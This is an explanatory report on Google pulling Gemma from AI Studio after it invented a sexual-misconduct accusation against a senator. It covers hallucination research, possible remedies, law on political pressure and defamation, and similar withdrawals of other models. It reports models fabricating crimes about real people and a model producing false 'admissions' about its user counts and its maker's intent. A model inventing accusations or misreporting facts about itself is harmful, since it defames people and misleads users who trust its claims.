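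Gemini also doesn't reliably abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated meanings for about 40% of the invented terms in *PhantomBench*. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that model's hallucination rate on *AA-Omniscience* as 91%, meaning that when it didn't get a question right, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemini may have done well on Blackburn's question because a lot has been written about her as a sitting senator, and it might do worse on a question about a county commissioner.

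So Gemini is weak evidence for her conclusion, and Llama 3.1 8B is much stronger. It came out before Gemma 3, is smaller than the 12-billion-parameter version, and fabricated a tenth as often about things that don't exist. Google could probably have trained Gemma to abstain more. That would have had a drawback, because Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented things also abstained more on real ones, and a developer who wants a small model to summarise text or sort emails may not care much about its answers on senators. But the drawback would have been worth accepting for questions about whether a named person has committed a crime, where a refusal is a small inconvenience to the user and a false "yes" can do serious damage.

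Some researchers think no amount of care would eliminate fabrication. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof that every language model will fabricate on some input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system which answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate. Such a system would be nearly useless as a chatbot. In practice the two positions are compatible, since Google could have prevented this particular fabrication, but a general-purpose model will still produce others.

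### Remedies short of withdrawal

The easiest remedy is a warning that the model invents facts. It may make readers more sceptical, but the false answer still appears, and whether the warning would help as a legal defence is a separate question. Google can put a warning on the download page, but it can't make an app built on a downloaded copy display one.

Connecting the model to a search engine helps more. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often decline to answer questions about invented terms after searching, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect less benefit for obscure subjects and for languages other than English. A model can also misreport text it has been given. In the news test by Wang and colleagues, between 7.8% and 21.3% of sentences had no support in the article the model had just received, although the detector used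 to find them was only about 90% accurate, so the true figures may be different. Search runs in software around the model, so a downloaded copy has it only if the user adds it, and it doesn't work on a phone with no connection.

A host could also filter answers that combine a person's name with a crime. The best evidence on filters concerns copyrighted text. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested a filter that blocks any run of words on a banned list, and found that it helped but didn't stop all copying. Fabrications are harder to catch because the wording changes each time and nobody can list it beforehand. Blocking every answer that contains the complainant's name would protect that person better, but it would also block true answers and answers about other people with the same name, and it wouldn't protect anyone who hadn't complained.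 Like search, a filter runs on the host's computers, so anyone running a private copy of the model can leave it out.

Telling the model to abstain when it lacks evidence is one remedy that a holder can apply to an existing copy in a minute. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested such an instruction on 50 questions. The instruction eliminated fabrication in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but it also made them refuse 10% of the questions they could have answered. Those models are probably much better at following instructions than a one-billion-weight Gemma, and Google cannot make holders use the instruction.

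Training can teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, then deducting nine points for a wrong answer and awarding one for a right answer. For any threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. *KARL* (2026) used a training method that rewards abstaining at the edge of a model's knowledge. On one set of questions, it cut the hallucination rate by 38.6% for Llama 3.1 and 20.3% for Qwen 2.5, and accuracy rose slightly for both. In the same experiments, a simpler reward scheme quickly led a model to abstain on everything. Google had already included examples of hedging and refusal in Gemma 3's training, and says they improved its factual accuracy. More training of this kind would produce new weights but leave the old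 ones unchanged. People who have copies of the old weights can retrain them, but the results are unpredictable. Google's medical derivative, MedGemma, fabricated about half as often as its parent model on invented medical terms, while medical and legal derivatives of Mistral fabricated more than their parent models.

One response to Blackburn's demand that Google remove the defamatory material from Gemma would be to try to delete it from the weights. Researchers call this unlearning, and it suits cases where a model has memorised something. Wei and colleagues found that it reduced copying of protected text but badly damaged the model's knowledge of the facts in that text. A fabricated story, however, is probably not stored in the weights, because the model assembles it when somebody asks. Google could edit the weights so that the model answers "no" to this question about the senator, but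 other people would be as exposed to false accusations as before. Copies made before the edit would also remain unchanged.

The remaining option is to release a corrected new version. It can combine better training with tests like the Apertus team's, but it helps only people who switch to it. Gemma 4 may be such a version, but Google hasn't published how often either generation invents accusations.

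## How political and legal pressure works on a developer

When Google took Gemma off AI Studio, a senator wanted the model shut down and an activist was suing Google over what its models had written about him. Either could explain the removal. If Google acted because the senator asked, the models people can use may come to depend on who holds office. If Google mainly feared paying damages, a private person with a good lawyer might have got the same result.

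### What stands behind a senator's letter

A senator's letter has no legal force, so Google could have let Blackburn's deadline pass without breaking any law. She couldn't fine the company or ban its product, and an ordinary committee member can't issue a subpoena alone.

She could still make a refusal unpleasant by questioning executives on camera, asking the committee's chairman to subpoena documents, sponsoring a bill or talking to the press. Representative Jim Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies in March 2025 to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that officials who demand documents often aren't trying to win in court. The documents may include embarrassing emails, which officials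 can use to shame a company into changing its policies.

Large internet companies also depend on the federal government in ways that newspapers don't. Justice Samuel Alito listed three in a 2024 dissent. Section 230, a federal statute, shields the companies from liability for what their users post, and Congress could repeal it. The government can bring antitrust cases against them. They rely on American diplomats when foreign regulators act against them. Blackburn controlled none of this, but such a company has reasons to stay on good terms with Congress and would lose little by giving up a free test page for a small model.

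### Persuasion and coercion

Under American law, officials may ask a company to stop carrying someone's speech, but they may not threaten the company to make it do so. Volokh (2025), a First Amendment scholar at the Hoover Institution, explained this distinction in written testimony for the Senate Commerce Committee three weeks before the Gemma hearing. The rule goes back to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a state commission had threatened to prosecute shops for selling books it considered pornographic. The Supreme Court held that the commission had violated the First Amendment by using threats to suppress some books that the state had no power to ban.

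The Court applied the same rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulators of pressing banks and insurers to drop it because of its advocacy for guns. The Court held unanimously that the NRA could sue, even though the regulators had put the pressure on other companies. (Volokh was one of the NRA's lawyers.)

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same year, shows how hard it is to bring such a case. Two states and five individuals sued Biden administration officials for pressing social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19 and other subjects. A federal appeals court found that some officials had probably coerced the companies. The Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, and it did not decide whether there had been coercion. As the Cato Institute explains, it wasn't clear whether the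 companies had removed the posts because of the government or would have removed them anyway.

Most disputes about coercion depend on what an official wrote and what the official could do to the recipient. Federal appeals courts have considered several cases somewhat similar to that of Blackburn's letter.

| Case | Who applied the pressure | What the official wanted | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
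| *Hammerhead v. Brezenoff* (1983) | A New York City welfare administrator, to department stores | To keep a board game mocking welfare off the shelves | Persuasion |
| *Penthouse v. Meese* (1991) | A federal commission on pornography, to retailers | A reply by a set date to claims that they sold pornography | Persuasion |
| *X-Men Security v. Pataki* (1999) | Two legislators, to public agencies | Investigations of a security firm, and no contract for it | Persuasion |
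| *Okwedy v. Molinari* (2003) | A borough president, to a billboard company | A discussion with his lawyer about an anti-gay billboard | A jury could find an implied threat |
| *Backpage v. Dart* (2015) | A sheriff, to Visa and Mastercard | To stop payments for adverts on a site that carried sex adverts | Probably coercion |
| *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023) | A US senator, to Amazon | Changes to how it promoted books with Covid misinformation, and a report in 14 days | Probably persuasion |

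The sheriff and the welfare administrator both wrote on official business, but only the sheriff could arrest people. He also told the card companies to "cease and desist" and asked for a contact within a week. The borough president is harder to classify because he had no direct control over billboards. But he mentioned how much money the company made in his borough, and the court thought the company could reasonably fear whatever power he did have.

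### How the Gemma letter would fare in court

*Kennedy v. Warren* is the closest match, since it also concerned a senator who wrote a public letter to a technology company and wanted an answer by a deadline. The court gave weight to the senator's lack of power to punish Amazon on her own. Blackburn likewise could not punish Google on her own. Her tone was harsher, because "shut it down" is worded as an order, though it had no legal force, and she had said it directly to a Google executive. But she did not threaten a penalty if Google refused. A court would most likely consider the letter persuasion.

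Blackburn had no power over anyone's licence, unlike Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters. In 2025, Carr told broadcasters, in remarks about the television host Jimmy Kimmel, that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Volokh thought this might have crossed the line into coercion.

The content of Blackburn's complaint also helps her, because the First Amendment doesn't protect defamation in the way it protects an unpopular opinion, and the rule in *Bantam Books* concerns officials who suppress protected speech. However, under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official can win damages for a false statement only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Gemma's story about Blackburn was false, but that alone wouldn't have entitled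 her to damages from Google.

Her demand also covered more than the false accusation. Shutting down Gemma would also have stopped the summaries, translations and programs people were using it to write. The commission in *Bantam Books* had a legitimate target too, since the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity either, but its threats also affected lawful books. If Blackburn had backed her demand with a threat, the defamation would have been a weak defence for such a broad demand.

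It's also hard to see who would have sued. Google could have, but it did not want a fight with the Senate. A developer who lost access to Gemma in AI Studio would have had to show that the senator caused the loss, though Google had publicly given a different reason. They would also have had to explain how they were injured when the API still worked and the weights could still be downloaded.

Blackburn could also have invoked the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in the course of legislative work, including questions to a witness at a hearing. But in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a senator could be sued over press releases and newsletters. A letter that a senator gives to the press is therefore less protected than a remark at a hearing, although a letter that asks for information could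 count as legislative work.

### The critics and the defamed senator

Political pressure can be legal and still harm free expression, and critics of the Gemma removal make their best arguments on this point. Jacob Mchangama, who runs the research group The Future of Free Speech, opened an essay on government censorship of chatbots with Blackburn's demand that Google shut Gemma down. He argues that people will get much of what they read through AI, and that governments have found they can shape it through "regulations, threats, and public shaming". His other examples include a Dutch regulator that warned before an election that chatbots gave biased voting advice.

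The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argues in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* that AI output is speech by the people who build and prompt the models, so officials who press a developer to change it are censoring those people. Its main example is Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, who threatened in July 2025 to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, which Bailey treated as possible consumer fraud. FIRE concedes that some critics disagree and that courts are still working out how the First Amendment applies.

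Bailey's letter was worse than Blackburn's in two ways. As an attorney general, he could investigate and sue, so his threat was real. He was also objecting to a ranking of presidents, which is an opinion and can't be false in the way that an invented crime is. People who cite both letters as examples of censorship overlook the strongest point in Blackburn's favor, which is that she was the victim. Anyone whom a widely available model falsely links to a sex crime, including an elected official, may complain to the company and ask it to stop.

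That reply is right about Blackburn's complaint, but it doesn't justify everything she did with it. She used her office to get attention that other victims can't get. A private citizen could not have confronted a Google vice president at a Senate hearing, and Google probably wouldn't have reacted to a private citizen's email within two days. Blackburn also asked for things that went beyond her own injury, including an account of how Google removes political bias from its models. Mchangama's worry applies much more to those demands than to her request that Google stop spreading a lie about her.

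Blackburn could have reduced the overlap by sending Google a demand through a private lawyer, limited to the false accusation, and keeping her questions about bias for the committee. Google would then have had to judge the demand on its merits, or could at least have said that it had.

### The JAWBONE Act

In June 2026, Cruz and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, introduced a bill against jawboning. The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) would make it unlawful for a federal agency, officer or employee to coerce a broadcaster, an online service or a provider of an AI system into changing or removing lawful speech. The bill defines coercion as taking a harmful action, threatening one or implying that one is possible. Courts would consider much the same factors as in the letter cases, including tone, power over the recipient, any mention of consequences, and whether the company acted against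 its own policies.

The bill responds to the problems that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. A plaintiff could sue over a failed attempt and ask for limited access to the government's records before a judge decided whether to dismiss the case. The plaintiff could also seek damages, which matters because a court order to stop jawboning is of little use once the official has left office. Agencies would have to log their communications with companies about speech, and the public could read summaries. The Cato Institute would prefer to let the public read the messages themselves. It also warns that early access to records could impose heavy costs in weak cases.

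The bill probably doesn't cover senators. It borrows a definition of "agency" that includes the executive branch and independent regulators. Lawyers don't ordinarily apply its other phrase, "officer or employee of the United States", to elected members of Congress. The sponsors didn't name members of Congress, and even if they had, the Speech or Debate Clause would protect much of what members do. So the bill, which came out of the committee's work on jawboning, probably wouldn't have applied to the demand that a member of that committee made at its October hearing.

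Even if the bill did cover senators, its definition of "information" includes only lawful expression that the First Amendment protects, so a plaintiff suing over Gemma would have to base the case on the rest of the model's output rather than the accusation. It's also unclear whether deleting a whole model counts as removing information that an AI system provides. The definition seems to be written for chatbot answers, and a hub that received a threat over a file of weights would have to persuade a court that the file was protected expression.

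The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 10 on 16 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). Three Democrats voted for it. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, had tried to remove the references to AI providers. She feared that a company could sue an Energy Department employee who asked it to stop its model explaining how to enrich uranium. The bill exempts investigations and enforcement under federal law, but no federal law governs what a model may explain, so the exemption might not apply. Cruz disagreed with her reading but promised to keep working on the issue.

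A plain request isn't coercion under the bill, so Cantwell's example is less alarming than it sounds. The request would become coercion if the employee had power over the company or hinted at consequences, and officials worried about uranium may well have that power and make such hints. An order based on a statute, such as the export-control order Anthropic received in June, would probably fall under the exemption.

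After the committee vote, the bill still had to pass the full Senate and the House. If they don't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Eric Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri, has a separate bill that would remove Section 230 protection from social media platforms that make content decisions because of government communications. Roll Call reports that Cruz promised to include it at the committee's next session on legislation. If a similar rule applied to AI developers, a company could face a legal penalty for giving in to a senator.

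### *Starbuck v. Google*

Starbuck's lawsuit is another possible explanation for the removal, and it doesn't depend on anyone's political office. He sued Google for defamation in Delaware on 22 October 2025, a week before the hearing. Judge Adams (2026) refused Google's request to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July 2026.

Starbuck says the trouble began in 2023, when Bard, then Google's chatbot, falsely tied him to a white supremacist. He complained on X and tagged Google and Pichai. A Google employee began corresponding with him the same day, but told him in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He sent Google two written complaints, dated 31 July and 12 August 2025, which reached its legal department.

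The lawsuit concerns 22 statements that Google's models generated after those complaints, from 14 August to 17 October. They included claims that Starbuck had raped a minor, had a criminal record, and had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google argued that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged three things: that anyone else saw the statements, that Google acted with actual malice, and that he suffered damage. It didn't argue that any of the statements were true.

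At this stage Judge Adams had to treat Starbuck's allegations as true and ask whether he could conceivably win. Delaware's test is easier to pass than the federal one, which requires a claim to be plausible. Adams stressed repeatedly that the question was whether Starbuck could possibly win, and denied Google's motion in full.

Some of the allegations that passed this test are strange. Starbuck alleged that a Google model had generated an "admission" that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a model he otherwise accused of constant lying. Adams replied that the model might have tracked its users and counted correctly. Starbuck also relied on a model's "admission" that Google had engineered it to harm people whose politics its executives disliked. The judge called this theory sensational but allowed it to proceed, and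 *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary on the case, focuses on it. Both admissions are probably fabrications, because a language model has no information about how many people have read its answers, or what its developer's executives intended, unless someone has supplied it. Evidence about how Google's models work should quickly settle whether the admissions were fabricated.

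Google argued that its products warn users about errors, so no reasonable reader would rely on the answers and nobody could infer malice. Adams declined to consider the warnings yet, because nothing before the court showed how they were worded, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them.

The written complaints helped Starbuck's case. Judge Adams had not seen their contents, but he thought they might have identified the false statements and reached the people responsible for the models' output, who then failed to act "even while they could do so". That would be evidence of actual malice. Google objected that the complaints had gone to its lawyers instead of its engineers. The objection has some basis, because a plaintiff must eventually show that particular people in the company had the required state of mind. But Adams would not assume that the legal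 department had no responsibility for what the models produce.

The ruling leaves nearly everything else open. Google had assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory, and Judge Adams took no position on whether Starbuck's claims were ultimately viable. Starbuck still has to find people who read the statements and prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than the one he has met. Adams also did not need to distinguish between Google's products. The opinion mentions Gemma by name once, as a "chatbot", and groups it with Gemini and Bard as "Google AI".

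### What a warning or a complaint can change

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court reached the opposite result in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI before trial, after both sides had gathered evidence. It found that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings and the circumstances, and that the journalist hadn't believed it. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it knew ChatGPT could make things up. The court rejected this because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect this answer to be false.

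The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Adams noted that the Georgia court had evidence about the warnings, while the Delaware court had only Google's word. Starbuck also says he told Google about the problem beforehand, whereas OpenAI had received no such complaint about Walters. Knowing that a model fabricates claims about a particular person might therefore be enough for actual malice, even if knowing that it fabricates in general is not.

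Starbuck had earlier sued Meta, in April 2025, after its AI assistant falsely said that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August without a ruling, and Meta agreed to consult him on political bias in its AI. The settlement set no precedent, but Google's lawyers could see that a company of similar size had preferred to settle with him.

A complaint is especially important for a hosted model because the model continues to generate answers after the complaint arrives. A newspaper has usually published an error before learning of it, so what the editors learn afterwards is weak evidence of what they knew at the time. A hosted model may repeat a false accusation to another reader the day after the company receives a complaint, and the defamed person can then argue that the company knew of the error before that answer appeared.

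Blackburn's letter gave Google unusually clear notice. The dated letter, sent to Google's chief executive, quoted a specific false statement and explained why it was false. If Gemma had repeated the accusation in AI Studio a week later, Google could hardly have claimed that nobody responsible knew about the problem. Her lawyers would still have had to prove that someone else read the accusation and that Google could have prevented the repetition, but they would have had a much better case than on the day she first typed the question.

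The financial side is easy to work out. Let D be what a company stands to lose if it loses the lawsuit, and let the chance of losing be p if it leaves the model up after a complaint and q if it removes it. Removal makes financial sense when

(p − q) × D > the cost of removing the model

Suppose D is $5 million and ignoring the complaint raises the chance of losing by two percentage points. Removal is then worth up to $100,000 to the company. These numbers are invented, but the free Gemma page in AI Studio probably earned Google very little, so even a small legal risk could outweigh its value. Taking Gemini offline would cost far more, and Google kept it running even though Starbuck was also suing over its answers. A company with a valuable product would prefer to filter answers about the complainant.

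Speed is another reason to withdraw the model. A developer can close the web page where people use it within hours, whereas investigating why it produced an answer takes longer, and it may produce another like it in the meantime. Closing the page needn't look like an admission of fault, since American courts generally don't allow a later precaution as evidence that the earlier conduct was wrongful.

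This incentive has drawbacks because it rewards a company for removing a model without checking whether the complaint is true. A politician who really had faced an accusation could send the same kind of letter as one who hadn't. The actual malice rule exists partly to stop powerful people from scaring publishers out of writing about them. If any answer given after a complaint could be treated as actual malice, a developer may find it simplest to have its models refuse all questions about people who complain.

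### How well liability explains the removal

Fear of liability would explain why Google acted fast and removed every size of Gemma. It would also explain why Google said so little, since a company's lawyers don't want it discussing the facts of a case it is defending. The emphasis on developers would fit too, because Google's defence is stronger if a model's users know that it makes mistakes.

The legal explanation fits the timing less well, because Google's legal department had received Starbuck's written complaints in the summer, but the company acted only after a senator took up the matter. It also doesn't easily explain why Google left the API running, since any repeat of the accusation there would have come from Google's own computers. Its lawyers may have thought that developers were less likely to believe such an answer, or that breaking customers' applications would cost too much.

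The legal risk was also less clear in October 2025 than it is now, so the next developer to receive a similar complaint will have more reason to worry. The Delaware ruling was nine months away, and the Georgia court had recently sided with OpenAI. Google's lawyers would have known the older rule that refusing to correct a falsehood can be evidence of malice, but no court had allowed a claim like Starbuck's to proceed against Google.

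The most likely explanation is that Blackburn's intervention made the problem public and urgent, while the lawsuit gave Google a business reason to do what she wanted, at least on the page where it had the least to lose. That makes the removal harder to condemn as a surrender to a politician. It also means that even a version of the JAWBONE Act that covered senators might not have changed the result.

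### Copies that other people run

No court appears to have ruled on whether a developer is liable for a false statement produced by a copy of its model that someone else runs. Walters's case concerned ChatGPT, which OpenAI hosts. Starbuck's case against Google involves Gemma, but Adams didn't discuss downloaded weights. His case against Meta settled.

Such a claim would probably be difficult under existing law. Defamation requires the defendant to publish the statement to someone, and a developer doesn't send anyone the answers that a stranger's computer generates. The weights don't contain the accusation as a sentence that the developer could be said to distribute. Actual malice would also be harder to prove, because Adams's reasoning about the ignored complaints depended on people at Google being able to correct the problem, and they can't correct a file on somebody else's laptop.

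A plaintiff might do better by focusing on the official download page, which the developer still controls. The plaintiff could argue that a company shares responsibility for what new users get from a model if it keeps offering that model knowing it will produce rape accusations against a particular person. The plaintiff could also claim that the model was defective when Google released it, which would move the case from defamation towards product liability. Either theory would be new, and a court might well reject both, since almost every language model will produce defamatory statements about somebody if enough people ask it questions.

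A business that serves Gemma from its own machines is in a weaker position than Google, because it delivers the answers and can switch the model off. A person defamed by those answers would do better to complain to that business than to Google. Under present law, the developer's safest course may then be to close its own chat page and leave the download open, even though the page is the only place it could have added a warning, a search tool or a filter.

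## Other withdrawals and what set them off

In November 2022 Meta closed the chat page for its science model Galactica but left the model available to download, much as Google did with Gemma three years later. The complaints about Galactica came from scientists, and no senator was involved. Since then developers and hosts have withdrawn other models after mockery on social media, an ethics dispute and a missed safety test, and the US government has forced a company to shut off a closed model. If Google treated Gemma much as companies under no political pressure treated their models, Blackburn's position as a senator may have mattered less than it seems to.

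### Two public demos that lasted two days

A research team at Meta trained Galactica, a family of five models with up to 120 billion weights, on scientific papers, textbooks and encyclopedias. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta advertised it as able to summarise academic literature, solve maths problems and write wiki articles. Meta opened a public demo on 15 November 2022, and scientists soon found that the model made things up.

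Michael Black, who directs the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried Galactica and wrote that its answers were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Some cited nonexistent papers and credited them to real researchers, much as Gemma later supplied links to news articles that didn't support its story. Others complained that Galactica didn't answer some queries at all. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible* reported that Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, had entered "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" and got no results, probably because of automated filters.

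Meta shut down the demo early on the Thursday. On Twitter, it thanked people for their feedback, said it had paused the demo "for now", and added that the models remained available to researchers. Anyone could still use the code, not only researchers, as The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* pointed out. The demo seems never to have come back, but the weights are still on Meta's Hugging Face page under a non-commercial licence. Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B*, the page for the largest version, shows 701 downloads in one recent month.

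Meta didn't say in the statement why it had paused the demo. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, blamed the critics, tweeting that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had acted "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She said Galactica was a research project that people had mistaken for a product. Google gave a very similar explanation for removing Gemma, also complaining that users had misunderstood what the model was for.

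Pineau also described the launch as low-key, which seems inconsistent with press reports from the time. An MIT Technology Review article, quoted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022), said that Meta had encouraged everyone to try the demo. If people expected a product, Meta was partly responsible.

One of Galactica's developers later gave a more candid account, which Willison (2023) quoted on his blog. The team had eight people, far fewer than other language model teams of the time, and it "lost situational awareness" under the workload. It released a base model, which had been through only the first stage of training, without checking it first. The demo carried four separate warnings about hallucinations, but they did not prevent the outcry, which suggests that a warning label may not be enough for other developers either.

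The French model Lucie had a similar launch and an even more embarrassing end. A consortium led by the software company Linagora developed it with money from France 2030, a state investment programme. Linagora opened a chat page on 23 January 2025 for what Le Bonbon's *"Lucie," the French AI supported by the government, shut down* (2025) described as a one-month trial.

When users asked Linagora's model about cow's eggs, it answered that cows produce them and that they are nutritious. It multiplied 5 by (3+2) and got 17. *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul* (Sugy, 2025) reports that the model also put the weight of the holes in a Gruyère at 10 to 20 grams and would imitate Adolf Hitler on request. Linagora closed the page on the Saturday.

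Linagora explained itself better than Meta or Google did. It said that it had released Lucie "prematurely", that it should have told users about the model's limits, and that "we were carried away by our own enthusiasm". It knew that the second stage of training was incomplete but wrongly thought it could open the page anyway. Sugy reported that the team did so partly to collect examples of what people ask, which it could use for further training. Galactica's developers had wanted the same thing from the demo of their own unfinished model.

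There is no report that any official asked Linagora to take Lucie offline, though the French government had political reasons to want that. Linagora didn't need an official to tell it that something was wrong, because the chatbot had just recommended cow's eggs. An account run by the education ministry had promoted the model on X and said that developers should adapt it for education during 2025, so people reasonably worried that it would soon be talking to schoolchildren. President Macron was also about to host an international AI summit in Paris, two weeks after the closure.

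Closing Lucie's chat page did not affect the model's weights. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) described both the base model and versions trained to follow instructions as public on Hugging Face. The European Open Source AI Index dates the release to February 2025, after the chat page had closed. In November, *Lucie-7B* (2025), from GENCI, the French agency that provides supercomputers for research, still described the weights as free to download.

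Linagora's general director told CNN that the team would update the model, test it privately and then relaunch it publicly (Guy, 2025, *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule*). There seems to be no report of that relaunch. The consortium has since moved on to a newer model, Luciole. OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1* describes a three-phase process for training it to follow instructions, a stage that Linagora had left incomplete in Lucie.

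In both cases the developer closed a free demo within about two days of opening it. Lucie's errors hurt hardly anyone except Linagora, so bad publicity was enough to make it close the demo. Google's quick response over Gemma therefore doesn't show that it feared a senator in particular, because Gemma's fault was more serious than Lucie's and the page was just as easy to close.

### When the host removes somebody else's model

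Hugging Face hosts models that people upload, so it sometimes has to decide whether to withdraw one whose maker wants to keep it online. The best-documented case is GPT-4chan, a derivative of the open-weight model GPT-J. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan in June 2022. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), he had trained it on 3.3 million threads from a notoriously racist board on the website 4chan. He had also used it to run bots that posed as people on the same board and posted more than 30,000 messages in a few days.

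Kilcher published a video about the experiment on 3 June, and Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, objected the same day. The argument soon moved to the model's page, where KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, asked Kilcher why he had let the bots post unfiltered. Oakden-Rayner argued that nobody should be able to download such a model freely, and suggested borrowing a system that hospitals use for patient data, in which researchers describe their project, sign an agreement and sometimes take an ethics course before getting access.

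Kilcher asked for one concrete harm that people could cause with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-J, the older GPT-2 or a list of swear words. He was asking about marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. The Gradient (2022) replied that Kilcher had done the first few steps of building a hate-speech bot for anyone who wanted one, even though he hadn't published the code for his bots. It also called it "borderline absurd" to demand proof of harm so soon after the release. Kilcher's question was a good one, but he couldn't answer it by checking for victims after only a few days.

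Hugging Face at first kept GPT-4chan available for download and disabled only the box on the model's page where visitors could try it. Clement Delangue, its chief executive, wrote that he thought the 4chan experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate" but that researchers could learn from the model, and that Kilcher had described its problems clearly. Several users replied that the box hardly mattered, since anyone who wanted to flood a website would download the weights. Hugging Face then hurriedly released a feature for restricting access to a model and applied it to GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards it blocked all downloads, as Delangue confirmed to Vice.

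It all happened within about three weeks of the video. A Hugging Face employee admitted that Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, when the access feature wasn't ready, and that the company probably should have asked him to wait.

Hugging Face had published its reasons for keeping the model, but it explained the removal much less clearly. The notice on the disabled page said that "given its research scope", using the model to generate harmful content counted as misuse. That rule is sensible for users but doesn't explain why a researcher who accepted it couldn't have the weights. Users had already downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. When one user wrote in the discussion that they wanted the model for research and couldn't load it, another posted links to copies of the files on GitHub and the Internet Archive.

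The other case of removal by a host involves models that made Xi Jinping, China's president, appear to sing. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* that Hugging Face had taken down several of them but left up models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden, then the US president. Michael Veale and Robert Gorwa, who study how AI platforms moderate content, had named two of the deleted models in a research paper.

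A co-founder of Hugging Face removed one of the models himself. He said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the underlying software, and that impersonating someone without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules. Either may be a fair reason to remove a model that imitates Xi singing, but both apply equally to one that imitates Biden.

A few weeks earlier, Hugging Face had confirmed that China had blocked its website. The company called the block "regrettable" and presumably wanted it lifted, so it had a motive to avoid offending the Chinese government. That might explain the difference, but 404 Media reported no request from Chinese officials. Hugging Face may instead have acted only on the models that somebody reported, which would be enough to produce this inconsistency. The company could have dispelled much of the suspicion by removing the Biden models too, or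 by explaining why it hadn't.

In principle this case is more worrying than Gemma's. Blackburn complained about a false accusation of a crime, whereas a song by a fake head of state is mostly satire, of a kind that governments like to suppress. But the case is a much weaker example of political pressure, because nobody has shown that there was any.

### A test that Microsoft forgot

In 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, which they described as one of the most powerful open models at the time, and deleted it a few hours later. The Information reported that they had "accidentally missed" a toxicity test that Microsoft required before release, which usually checks how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media, so the public explanation is limited, but it is specific and there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

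Nobody outside Microsoft seems to have complained. The company was enforcing its own procedure, which is among the most respectable reasons for a withdrawal, and a missed test doesn't mean the model would have failed it. Microsoft also tried to remove more than Meta, Linagora or Google did, because it deleted the weights themselves from the official pages.

WizardLM-2 was up for only a few hours, but by then several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet. If Microsoft had run the test late and the model had failed, Microsoft could have kept its own page closed, but the copies would have kept circulating without the test result.

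The deletion may even have drawn attention to the model. People who would have overlooked another Microsoft release might well have wanted a copy of one the company had deleted. There is no way to tell how many of the downloads happened for that reason.

### An order that shut a closed model for 19 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The export-control order against foreign nationals arrived three days later, and Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular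 frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

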